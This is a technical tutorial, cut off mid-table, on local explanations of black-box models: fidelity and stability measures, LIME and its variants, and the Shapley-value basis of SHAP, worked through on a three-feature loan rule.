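# Local Explanations of Black-Box Models: Methods, Fidelity and Stability

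## What a local explanation is, and what fidelity and stability mean

A local explanation of a machine-learning model is an account of why the model gave one particular output, such as refusing a loan or labelling a brain scan "tumour". People mostly want these explanations for black-box models, which they can query for outputs but whose internals they cannot see or do not use. A local post-hoc explanation is produced after training and accounts for a single prediction without changing the model.

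People who can only query a model may still have to give reasons for its decisions, or be entitled to receive them. In the United States, a lender that turns down an applicant must send a notice giving the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reports that the official interpretation of the regulation requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This was easy when lenders used scorecards, but it is harder now that some use models from which nobody can read the reasons directly. Reasons are also useful to a doctor who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, or a developer who wants to find the accidental pattern behind an error. Often the person asking cannot see inside the model. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature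 Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) points out that customers of language-model companies typically reach the model through an API, an interface that takes inputs and returns outputs.

### Local and global, post-hoc and readable, agnostic and not

A global explanation covers a model's behaviour across a whole dataset. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, consider it useful mainly before deployment, when somebody has to decide whether to trust the model at all; local explanations suit a person who reviews decisions one at a time. A global statement such as "income matters most" can be true without telling an applicant who has an income why they were refused.

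A short decision tree or a small set of rules needs no separate explanation, because a reader can follow how it produces each output. Some researchers would rather use such readable models than explain opaque ones, but Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) object in *ABLE* that readable models have difficulty with complex relationships in the data.

Post-hoc methods also differ in the access they need. Gradient methods compute how steeply the output rises or falls as each input value changes slightly, so they require a model whose output varies smoothly with its input and, in practice, access to its internals. Some methods depend on one architecture. Grad-CAM, which draws heatmaps over images, needs the internal layers of a convolutional network. Model-agnostic methods only need to query the model. They change the input, record the new output and infer from many such pairs what the original output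 depended on. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) include among these the methods that fit a simple model around the input, search for a rule or hide parts of the input.

Interest in machine explanations predates black-box models. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, could list the hand-written rules behind a diagnosis of a blood infection, but a neural network has no such rules to list. The best-known model-agnostic methods are LIME (2016), which fits a simple model around one input, and SHAP (2017), which divides a prediction among the features. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) traces the field's rapid growth to a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. By 2018, surveys had begun to catalogue the methods. Testing the explanations has since become a separate area of research. In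 *Unifying VXAI* (2025), Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues found 362 publications that propose measures of an explanation's quality, and sorted the measures into 41 groups.

### The loan rule

A toy model lets us check explanations by hand. A lender records three yes/no facts about each applicant: whether they have income (A), savings (B) and a guarantor (C), someone who promises to repay if the applicant does not. The facts are independent, and each is equally likely to be yes or no. The model approves an applicant who has income and at least one of savings and a guarantor: A and (B or C).

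| Income (A) | Savings (B) | Guarantor (C) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | refuse |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | no | yes | refuse |
| no | no | no | refuse |

The eight cases are equally likely and three end in approval, so the rule approves 3/8 of applicants. We need to explain the approval of the applicant in the first row, who has all three features.

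Anyone who can see the rule can tell that this applicant needed the income and only one of the other two. An explainer that can only submit applicants and collect decisions should reach a compatible answer. Researchers use the same kind of test at full scale. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) describes a "white box check", in which an explanation method runs on a transparent model whose decision process the testers know.

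### Removing a feature

A feature is one part of an input, such as a fact about a person, a word or a patch of pixels. An attribution is a number that represents a feature's contribution to one prediction. The obvious way to find that contribution is to remove the feature and see how the prediction changes, but most models cannot run with a feature missing. The loan rule, for example, needs all three answers.

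Removing a feature therefore means replacing its value. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 methods all simulate the absence of features, but differ in how they simulate it, which output they examine, and how they summarize the results as a score or a short list. Some methods use a fixed replacement value, such as zero or a grey pixel. Others draw replacement values at random and average the model's outputs over the draws. The reference distribution is the set of possible replacement values and their probabilities.

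The choice matters even with only three yes/no features. For the applicant who has all three, the effect of removing savings and guarantor together depends on what removal means. If it means setting both to "no", the rule rejects the application. If it means redrawing each with even odds, the rule still approves three times in four, because it rejects only when both come up "no". If it means setting removed features to "yes", nothing changes for this applicant, and every feature appears to have no effect. All three answers are valid, because each compares the applicant with somebody different.

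There are two ways to draw random replacement values. The marginal approach ignores the features that stay, while the conditional approach draws values that usually occur with theirs. Sarpong and Commey, who use these names, note that the two agree in general only when the features are independent. The loan rule's features are independent, so the two approaches agree there. Real features are seldom independent, and replacing one without regard to the others can produce an off-distribution input, which is an altered input unlike anything in the model's training data.

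Suppose the even odds no longer hold because the lender had only ever accepted guarantors from people with an income. Its records would then lack the two rows with a guarantor and no income. A model trained on the other six rows might learn the loan rule, or it might equally learn "approve anyone with a guarantor, and anyone with both income and savings", which gives the same decisions on those rows. If an applicant with income, savings and a guarantor then lost their income, a model using the loan rule would refuse them and a model using the other rule would approve them. The lender would have no record to show which decision was right.

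Sridhar and colleagues show the same problem in a medical image. Their classifier correctly labelled a brain scan "tumour", but when they blacked out irrelevant patches, the label changed to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. An explainer that relied on this change would attribute the diagnosis to the irrelevant patches.

### Two senses of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches the model. It does not directly measure whether the model is right. If the lender approves somebody who later defaults, a faithful explanation still lists the income and savings, because those produced the approval. The literature uses the word for two different versions of this idea, which causes a good deal of confusion.

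Some methods fit a simple model, called a surrogate, to imitate the black box near one input. Surrogate fidelity measures how closely the surrogate, or any other model the explainer trains for this purpose, reproduces the black box's outputs. If the surrogate for the loan rule is "approve whoever has an income" and the neighbourhood is the eight cases, the surrogate agrees with the rule in seven of them, so its surrogate fidelity is 7/8.

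The surrogate's one error is for the applicant with an income but neither savings nor a guarantor, so it is right in only three of the four cases with an income. That applicant is the sort of person who would read "income gets you approved" and apply. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) treats this as a general weakness of averaging, because a surrogate can be accurate on average over the whole neighbourhood and still fail in the part that its own explanation describes.

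An explanation has attribution fidelity, which many authors call faithfulness, if the features it names are those the black box relies on. High surrogate fidelity does not guarantee this. Suppose the lender's records include a fourth fact, the applicant's district, and everyone with an income lives in the north and everyone without one in the south. The surrogate "lives in the north, and has savings or a guarantor" then matches the loan rule on every applicant in the records, but it names a feature that the rule never uses. The surrogate and the rule can differ only on an applicant who breaks the pattern, with an income in the south or without one in the north, and any such applicant is an off-distribution input. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved more generally that a surrogate can match every output of a black box and still mislead about which features the black box uses.

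Attribution fidelity is hard to measure because the exact claim an explanation makes is rarely specified. Giving "income" as the reason for the approval might mean that the decision depends on income, or that income was enough. For the applicant with all three facts, the first claim is true, because the application would be refused without income. The second is false, because income alone would also lead to refusal. Shanklin and colleagues find that published tests disagree for the same reason, since an explanation can pass one test and fail another when the tests check different claims. They conclude that which claim to test has to depend on how the explanation will be used. This seems right for something like a loan notice, though it means that calling an explanation "faithful" is incomplete without saying which claim was tested.

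One widely used measure can give the same attributions for the same model different scores, depending on how the tester chooses which features to remove. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) defines infidelity as an average squared error, so lower is better. In its simplest form, for yes/no features, the tester draws a group of features at random, adds up their attributions to predict how far the output will fall without them, removes them, and squares the difference between the predicted and actual fall. Suppose approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, removing a fact means setting it to "no", and the applicant with all three facts gets an attribution of 1 for income and 0 for each of the others. If the tester removes only one fact at a time, the infidelity is 0, a perfect score. If the tester draws from all seven possible groups with equal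 probability, the infidelity rises to 1/7, because removing savings and guarantor together leads to a refusal when the attributions predicted no change.

### Three senses of stability

Stability means that an explanation stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. An irrelevant change can come from randomness between runs, from the input or from the model.

Re-run stability is whether a method gives the same explanation each time it is run on the same input and model. Methods that sample altered inputs at random, such as LIME, can lack it. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) tests for it by repeating the computation with different random seeds and averaging the similarity of the results. Explanations that differ between runs can all be correct. For example, an explainer might report the shortest list of facts sufficient for approval. For the applicant with income, savings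 and a guarantor, there are two such lists, income with savings and income with guarantor. If the explainer breaks the tie at random, the applicant may get a different list on each run.

An explanation method has input stability if it gives nearly identical explanations for nearly identical inputs. For example, suppose "income" means a salary above some threshold. If two otherwise identical applicants have salaries far above the threshold that differ by one pound, they should get the same reasons. Yeh and colleagues measure the largest change in the explanation that a small change in the input can cause.

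Such a change may not always be a fault. The rule approves both the applicant who has all three facts and one who lacks only the guarantor, but only the second needs savings to be approved, so a faithful explanation has to differ between them. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) raises the general difficulty that when explanations of neighbouring inputs diverge, the cause may be an unstable explainer or a real change in the model's behaviour, and the measure cannot distinguish the two.

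Retraining stability is whether an explanation stays the same when an equally accurate model replaces the first. It fails in the earlier example of the lender who took guarantors only from people with an income. Both candidate models fit every record, but setting one fact at a time to "no" explains the same approval differently under each. Under the loan rule, removing income changes the decision. Under the other model, no single removal does, so the approval seems to depend on no particular fact. *False Sense of Security* (2023), which studies classifiers that detect internet domains generated by malware, notes that security analysts receive updated models whenever a new malware family appears, and that explanations that shift with each update would confuse them.

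The names are not standard. Dembinsky and colleagues use "consistency" for re-run stability and "continuity" for input stability, while Khadka and colleagues use "stability" for both.

A stability score in any of the three senses means little without a fidelity score. An explainer that answers "because of your income" to everybody is perfectly stable in all three senses, but its answer is wrong for an applicant who has an income and was refused because they lacked savings or a guarantor. Yeh and colleagues show that this kind of "vacuous constant explanation" gets the best possible score for input stability, and Laugel and colleagues make the same criticism.

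### Measuring information in bits

Several methods choose features by how much information they carry about the model's output, and that requires a unit. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so rare outcomes carry more. Under the loan rule an approval carries log₂(8/3) = 1.415 bits and a refusal log₂(8/5) = 0.678. Entropy is the average over outcomes:

H = 3/8 × 1.415 + 5/8 × 0.678 = 0.954 bits.

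A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a decision that always comes out the same way has an entropy of 0. Somebody who knows the rule but nothing about the applicant is therefore almost as uncertain about the lender's decision as about a coin toss.

Mutual information is the average number of bits that knowing one quantity supplies about another. Suppose this person learns whether the applicant has an income. If the applicant has none, refusal is certain and the remaining entropy is 0. If the applicant has one, the rule approves three cases in four, which leaves 0.811 bits. The two answers are equally likely, so on average 0.406 bits remain, and income has supplied 0.954 − 0.406 = 0.549 bits (calculated before rounding). Savings alone supply only 0.049 bits, as does a guarantor alone. Income and savings together supply 0.704 bits, more than the 0.598-bit sum of their separate contributions,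 because savings matter only to people with an income.

These are averages over all applicants, and an average can fit an individual badly. Knowing that a person has no income removes all the uncertainty, but knowing that the applicant with all three has an income leaves most of it.

The last of the three quantities, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. For distributions P and Q it is

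D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂(P(y)/Q(y)),

summed over the outcomes y. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Let P be the decisions for people with an income (3/4 approved, 1/4 refused) and Q the decisions for everybody (3/8 and 5/8). The divergence is 0.420 bits. With P and Q swapped it is 0.451, so the order matters, and KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For people without an income, whom the rule always refuses, the divergence from the overall distribution is 0.678 bits. The average of 0.420 and 0.678 is 0.549, the mutual information between income and decision again. That is no coincidence: mutual information always equals the average divergence between what one expects after learning a fact and what one expected before.

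KL divergence also measures the damage in the brain-scan example. Sridhar and colleagues compare how often a classifier chooses each label on masked inputs and on intact ones. They argue that if masking removed information neutrally, the two sets of frequencies would match and the divergence would be zero.

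## LIME: fitting a simple model around one input

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a small linear model to a black box's outputs around one input and presents the coefficients as the explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), reasoning that a model too complicated to summarize as a whole may still behave simply near a single input. It became one of the most widely used explanation methods, and researchers have studied its faults closely.

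### The algorithm

The black box may work on raw pixel values or on long lists of numbers that stand for words, neither of which means much to a reader. LIME first describes the input as a list of recognizable parts, each marked 1 if present and 0 if absent. Every part is present in the input being explained, so its description is all ones.

LIME then switches parts off at random, representing each combination as a row of ones and zeros called a mask. For each mask, it alters the input by replacing the absent parts with something else, then queries the black box. If the black box is a classifier, LIME records the predicted probability of the class being explained.

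Altered inputs that resemble the original should count for more, so each gets a weight

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where D is the distance between the original x and the altered input z, and σ is the kernel width. An input at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has 0.02. A small σ confines the explanation to near copies of the original, while a very large one treats all the altered inputs alike.

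The explanation is the simple model g that minimizes

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), with L = Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here f is the black box and z′ is the mask that produced z. L is the weighted sum of the surrogate's squared errors, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For linear models, Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero if g uses at most K features and to infinity otherwise, which caps the length of the explanation.

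LIME selects K features with Lasso, because trying every set of K features would take too long. Lasso is a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly zero. As the penalty is reduced, features enter the model one at a time. LIME keeps K of them and refits their coefficients by ordinary weighted least squares. The released software can also skip the selection and use ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without removing any. In 2016, a laptop took under three seconds to explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest using 5,000 altered inputs, and about ten minutes to explain one prediction of an image network.

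To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words per review, so they knew which words each prediction depended on. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered over 90% of those words on average. They also built a deliberately bad classifier that separated wolves from huskies by detecting snow, and showed its predictions to 27 graduate students. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

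### Text, images and tables

The general recipe leaves open what the parts are and what "absent" means, and the released software answers differently for each kind of data.

For text, the parts are the distinct words. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the software picks a random number of these words and deletes every copy of each. If a review uses "good" ten times, LIME either removes them all or keeps them all, so it cannot find that only one of them mattered.

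For images, the parts are superpixels, which are patches of adjacent pixels with similar colour. The software keeps or removes each patch with equal probability and, by default, fills a removed patch with its own average colour. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, point out that a nearly uniform patch hardly changes when it is filled this way, so its coefficient may be close to zero even if the black box relies on it.

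Tables need an extra step, because a salary is not present or absent. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out the default procedure:

1. The software cuts each numeric column into four bins that hold equal shares of the data. An applicant's salary becomes, say, "in the third quarter of salaries".
2. For each new row it picks one bin per column at random, then draws a value within that bin from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges.
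3. A part counts as present if the new value landed in the same bin as the original.

The software draws each column separately, even when the columns are strongly correlated. This is the marginal approach to removal, and it can produce rows unlike any real applicant. Because of the bins, LIME also gives the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, for any two applicants who share all their bins, while its explanations may differ greatly for two applicants on either side of a bin edge.

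### The loan rule

The loan rule uses only three yes/no facts, so we can use all eight masks without random sampling. To explain the approval of the applicant who has all three, we let "off" mean "no", give every mask the same weight, and fit a linear model to the rule's outputs. With equal weights and independent parts, each coefficient is the average output with the part on minus the average output with it off. The rule approves three of the four masks with income and none without it, so income's coefficient is 0.75. It approves two of the four masks with savings and one of the four without, so the coefficient for savings is 0.25, as is the guarantor's. The intercept is −0.25.

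| Income | Savings | Guarantor | Loan rule | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | 1 | 1.00 |
| on | on | off | 1 | 0.75 |
| on | off | on | 1 | 0.75 |
| on | off | off | 0 | 0.50 |
| off | on | on | 0 | 0.25 |
| off | on | off | 0 | 0.00 |
| off | off | on | 0 | 0.00 |
| off | off | off | 0 | −0.25 |

The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the surrogate reproduces. The squared errors in the table add up to 0.5 and the squared deviations of the rule's outputs from their average add up to 1.875, so R² = 1 − 0.5/1.875 = 0.73.

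This answer is reasonable in that it puts income first and treats savings and a guarantor as equals, but it doesn't show the "or" between them. A reader who sees 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25 will probably conclude that savings and a guarantor each add a little, when an applicant needs either one and gains nothing from having both. The largest error is for the applicant with only an income, whom the surrogate places halfway between refusal and approval. No linear formula in the three facts fits these eight cases better, so the missing 0.27 comes from the choice of a linear surrogate and not from a shortage of data.

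The coefficients are not shares of the output either. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a given shape is lit. When the shape spans p superpixels, each gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1). A shape spanning four superpixels therefore gives four coefficients of about 1/8, although hiding any one of them changes the output from 1 to 0.

### The kernel width

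Equal weights correspond to a very large kernel width. If each fact switched off instead divides a mask's weight by nine, masks with one, two and three facts off have weights of 1/9, 1/81 and 1/729. The same regression then gives income a coefficient of 0.99 and the other two facts 0.09 each, with a weighted R² of 0.92. The fit has improved, but savings now contribute almost nothing to the explanation. This applicant has both savings and a guarantor, and the output changes only if both are lost. The narrower kernel gives less weight to the masks where both are off. Each set of coefficients describes its own neighbourhood correctly, but a user who sees only one set cannot tell how much the choice of width affected it.

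Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied what LIME does when the black box is linear, a case where the right answer is obvious. To make the mathematics manageable, they changed the tabular method slightly, mainly by measuring distance between actual values instead of bins. Given enough samples, each coefficient approaches a value proportional to the black box's slope for that feature, and the coefficients of features the black box ignores approach zero. LIME therefore finds the right features but does not recover the sizes of their effects. For the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, in which the two features matter equally, LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1.

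Binning causes this. For a linear black box, the coefficient depends on the difference between the feature's weighted average inside the input's bin and its weighted average outside, and the kernel width shifts both averages. At some widths the averages are equal and the coefficient is zero. In the same example, reducing the width from 1 to 0.53 brought x₂'s coefficient to zero while x₁ kept its coefficient, with no warning in the output.

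*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* analyses the default software and partly withdraws that result. In this software, a sample's weight depends only on how many of its bins differ from the input's. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, for a linear black box, no choice of width can then cancel a feature, though the number of bins can. With data spread evenly between −10 and 10 and an input near the middle, going from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero, because the average of the middle bin equals the average of all the others. For non-linear models, the width can again distort the explanation. On a model trained to rate wines, one feature's coefficient changed sign as the width varied, so the width determined whether the feature appeared to raise or lower the rating.

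The text version has the same problem. Mardaoui and Garreau show that when the black box is linear, a word's coefficient is roughly the model's own weight for the word multiplied by its TF-IDF score, which is high for words that are frequent in the document and rare elsewhere. This is sensible, but in one of their experiments with a more complicated model, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The default width is 0.25, and they know of no principled way to choose the width.

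Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths for tabular data, because all the coefficients shrink to zero as the width does. But a model fitted with a large width is hardly local. The default width for tabular data grows with the square root of the number of columns, and Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) argue in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* that it is too large to count as local.

### Sampling noise

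An image with 100 patches has about 10³⁰ possible masks, so LIME has to sample them, and its coefficients vary between runs on the same input because each run draws different masks. For the loan rule with equal weights, the surrogate's typical error is 0.25 and each fact's on/off value has a standard deviation of 0.5. With n random masks, each coefficient therefore has a standard error of about 0.25/(0.5√n) = 0.5/√n, which is 0.05 for 100 masks and 0.016 for 1,000.

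Income's coefficient is larger than the other two by 0.5, far too much for noise of that size to change its rank. Savings and guarantor have equal true coefficients, so either is equally likely to rank higher in a given run. If the user asks for the top two features, about half the runs will return income and savings, and the other half will return income and guarantor. Using more masks shrinks the gap between the two estimated coefficients, but either one is still equally likely to be larger.

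In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) measured how much LIME's explanations change when it is rerun on the same input. For a random forest that classifies breast tumours from 30 measurements, they explained one prediction 100 times, with 1,000 altered inputs each time, and asked for the five most important features. Only three features appeared in every run. LIME was much less repeatable on a recurrent neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 features (24 hourly readings of 25 variables). They scored agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five with four features in common score 4/6, or 0.67. LIME's lists for the sepsis model scored between 0.17 and 0.37.

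S-LIME deals with this by adjusting the number of samples as it runs. Each time Lasso is about to add a feature, S-LIME compares the two strongest candidates and estimates whether the stronger one would still rank first in a fresh sample. If that is too uncertain, it calculates how many samples would make the choice reliable enough, draws them and starts again. On the tumour example, the lists of one to four features became identical across 20 runs, and the lists of five scored 0.85. For the two sepsis patients in the paper, every score was at least 0.78. The method needs an upper limit on samples, because it would never stop if two features were exactly equal. Savings and guarantor are equal in this way, so S-LIME would usually draw more masks until it hit the limit and then report whichever feature happened to be ahead.

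### When the weights cause the noise

Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found in *GLIME* that the weights make LIME less stable, although Ribeiro and colleagues had expected them to make it "fairly robust to sampling noise". For an image with 20 patches and a kernel width of 0.25, a typical random mask hides ten patches and has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a mask that hides a single patch has a weight of only about 10⁻⁷, and just two random masks in 100,000 hide one patch or none. Nearly all the samples therefore have almost no effect on the fit. The ranking depends on the few samples with larger weights, and the ridge penalty outweighs even these, pulling every coefficient towards zero.

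How far this applies depends on the distance used. Tan and colleagues' figures use the Euclidean distance between masks, whose square is the number of hidden patches. Garreau and Mardaoui report that the released image software uses the cosine distance, also with a width of 0.25. Under that formula, a half-hidden image keeps a weight of about 0.5. The same width can therefore produce almost no neighbourhood or a very broad one.

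GLIME is a family of methods that build LIME's sample weights into the sampling. GLIME-Binomial hides each patch with a probability set by the kernel width and weights every sample equally. With unlimited samples it gives the same coefficients as LIME, so it can only reduce sampling noise. Tan and colleagues compared the top 20 patches across ten random seeds on 100 ImageNet photographs. With a kernel width of 0.25, LIME's Jaccard index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME-Binomial became stable with 200 to 400.

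That last figure is somewhat suspect. Under the paper's formula, GLIME-Binomial at this width hides any given patch about once in nine million draws, so a few hundred samples would almost certainly all be copies of the intact photograph. A regression on identical copies gives the same result every time but can't show which patch matters. If the experiment followed the formula as printed, the explanations at this width were stable only because the samples were identical. The comparisons at larger widths, where GLIME-Binomial also needed fewer samples than LIME, are better evidence.

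GLIME-Gauss departs further from LIME by adding small random noise to the image itself, so it needs no replacement colour and its samples stay close to the original. In these experiments, LIME's R² was near zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5, while GLIME-Gauss and its related variants had higher values. They also explain how the output responds to slight changes in the image, whereas LIME explains how it responds to the loss of whole patches.

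### Priors, fixed neighbourhoods and tuned widths

Other repairs use information besides fresh samples. *BayLIME* (2020) uses Bayesian statistics to combine the samples with prior knowledge about the coefficients, and reports more consistent repeated explanations, less sensitivity to the kernel settings and better fidelity. These benefits depend on the prior. Suppose our prior sets the guarantor's coefficient at zero and carries as much weight as n masks. After n real masks, the estimate will settle around 0.125, halfway between zero and the true 0.25. The prior also halves the noise, so repeated runs will agree more closely with each other, but around the wrong value.

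DLIME removes the randomness. It groups the training data into clusters and fits the surrogate to existing records near the input, so the same input always gets the same explanation. Zhou and colleagues object that this requires access to the training data and works poorly when few records are nearby.

In the loan example, an explanation can be perfectly stable across runs and fit better than before, yet have a worse attribution. Suppose again that the lender only ever accepted guarantors from people with an income, so its records cover six of the eight cases. Fitting the surrogate to one record of each case gives coefficients of 0.50 for income, 0.33 for savings and 0.50 for the guarantor. These are the same on every run, and R² rises to 0.78. The explanation gives a guarantor the same weight as an income, although the rule approves nobody without an income and many people without a guarantor.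 Because the records contain no one with a guarantor but no income, the regression attributes some of income's effect to the guarantor.

OptiLIME tunes the kernel width without changing the sampling. Its designers observed that wider kernels tend to give more repeatable explanations and narrower ones a closer local fit, so it searches for a width that balances the two. Zhou and colleagues note that this does not reduce the noise at any given width. It does make the compromise explicit, whereas the default settings leave the choice to the software.

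### Better surrogates: HF-LIME and ABLE

None of these repairs helps if a linear model can't fit the black box well near the input. After stabilizing the sepsis explanations, Zhou and colleagues warn that a linear model with a few features may not suit a recurrent network. Two methods from 2025 try to improve the fit itself.

HF-LIME, from Shrestha and colleagues, changes both the samples and the surrogate. It draws altered inputs from a ball around the original, with a distribution that matches the kernel, a technique taken from the earlier method LEMON (2023). It then fits multivariate adaptive regression splines, which join straight segments at bends and can include products of features. The researchers tested it on five tabular datasets (wine, diabetes, breast cancer, credit and liver disease) with three kinds of black box (naive Bayes, a random forest and a neural network) and six kernel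 widths. In each setting they compared the surrogate's predicted probabilities with the black box's on 50,000 fresh points in the neighbourhood. HF-LIME's typical error was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. LEMON's error was already 47% lower than LIME's, so much of HF-LIME's gain over LIME comes from the sampling and only part from the splines.

LEMON had a lower error than HF-LIME in two of the 90 settings. One was the breast cancer network at LIME's default width, where the errors in probability were 0.985 for LIME, 0.287 for HF-LIME and 0.228 for LEMON. Shrestha and colleagues also call HF-LIME more stable, meaning that its error varies less from one input to another. They did not test whether repeated runs give the same explanation.

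They also did not test attribution fidelity, which is harder to assume with a flexible surrogate. If A, B and C stand for income, savings and guarantor, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the formula AB + AC − ABC reproduces the loan rule exactly, with an R² of 1. To get one number per feature, HF-LIME combines the coefficients of all the terms that involve the feature. If it simply adds them, income gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, while savings and guarantor each get 1 − 1 = 0. The summary then omits the "savings or a guarantor" condition entirely, even though the surrogate matches the rule perfectly.

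ABLE, from Khadka and colleagues, focuses on the decision boundary, where the black box's output changes. If an applicant is far from the boundary, almost every small alteration leads to the same decision, and a surrogate can match those decisions without learning what would have led to a refusal. ABLE starts from 150 slightly altered copies of the input. For each copy, it runs an adversarial attack, a search for the smallest change that flips the black box's label. It then runs a second attack from the flipped point to restore the original label. The two resulting points lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary, and a logistic regression fitted to all 150 pairs gives the explanation.

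Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on six public tabular datasets, including credit default, income and forest cover, with three neural networks for each. They explained 100 inputs per dataset and repeated everything with ten random seeds. The best variant of ABLE had an average R² of 0.906, against 0.502 for LIME. The gap was much wider on forest cover with a plain neural network, at 0.972 against 0.026. LIME did better on the income data with a network called TabNet, reaching 0.946 against 0.874 for the best variant of ABLE.

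There are two reasons to discount the averages. First, three of ABLE's four variants use gradients, so they need access to the model's internals. The variant that only sends queries, and so suits a true black box, averaged an R² of 0.831 and took two to four seconds per explanation, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for LIME. Second, the R² values are not directly comparable, because the researchers scored each method on points from its own neighbourhood. ABLE's was a small ball around the input, where a linear model fits more easily.

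In the same experiments, the researchers changed an input slightly and compared the five most important features before and after. The average Jaccard index was 0.878 for LIME, 0.903 for GLIME and 0.901 for ABLE's query-only variant. GLIME's explanations were more stable than LIME's, but they fitted the black box no better, with both methods averaging an R² of 0.502.

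## SHAP: dividing a prediction among the features

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its average output, and divides it among the features. The shares add up exactly to that difference, which LIME's coefficients need not do. For the loan rule, LIME gave 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, a total of 1.25 for an output that cannot exceed 1. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the formula for the shares from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members.

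### The Shapley value

In game theory, v(S) is what a group S of players can earn without the others. In SHAP the players are features, and v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their values and the explainer removes the rest.

In this example, removing a fact about the applicant with income, savings and a guarantor means redrawing it as "yes" or "no" with equal probability. The probability of approval under the loan rule is 3/8 when no facts are kept and 3/4 when only income is kept. It is 1/2 when savings, the guarantor or both are kept without income, because the redrawn income is "yes" half the time. It is 1 when income and at least one of the other facts are kept.

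A fact contributes whatever it adds to v, but that depends on which facts are already there. Savings add 1/8 to an empty group, 1/4 to income, and nothing to a guarantor. The Shapley value averages these contributions over every order in which the facts could arrive:

| Order of arrival | Income adds | Savings add | Guarantor adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, savings, guarantor | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
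| income, guarantor, savings | 3/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| savings, income, guarantor | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| savings, guarantor, income | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| guarantor, income, savings | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| guarantor, savings, income | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Average | 11/24 | 2/24 | 2/24 |

With d features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

summed over all groups S that lack i. The factor with the factorials is the fraction of orders in which the features in S, and no others, arrive before i.

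The appeal of the formula is that no other division meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the whole difference, here 1 − 3/8 = 5/8.
- Two features that add the same amount to every group get the same share, as savings and the guarantor do.
- A feature that never changes v gets nothing.
- If we add two games together, each feature's shares add up too, so the explanation of an average of two models is the average of their explanations.

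Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from slightly different conditions. They replace the last condition with consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, the feature's share must not fall.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object that the condition about adding games largely determines how credit is divided but has little to do with explanation. It suits models that are themselves sums. For a product of independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, even if one value is huge and the rest are small. They also borrow an example from the philosophy of explanation with the same form as the loan rule. A beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right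 and it has either of two mutations. People asked to explain the wings prefer to cite the temperature, which was necessary, rather than either mutation, which was not. SHAP gives all three a share, as it does with savings and the guarantor, and a reader can't see the "or" in the values 11/24, 2/24 and 2/24 any more than in LIME's.

Lundberg and Lee have some evidence that people like SHAP's division. They described a sickness score that was 2 for a patient with both fever and cough and 5 for a patient with only one of them, then asked 30 people to divide the credit for a score of 2. The answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME. But because they asked people to divide the score, the answers are not evidence that it should be divided, which is the point in dispute.

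### Compared with whom?

The 3/8 at the start of the calculation came from our choice of reference distribution. If removing a fact means setting it to "no", the shares become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which add up to 1. Setting removed facts to "no" compares the applicant with somebody who has nothing. We can just as well use any other person:

| Compared with | Income | Savings | Guarantor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
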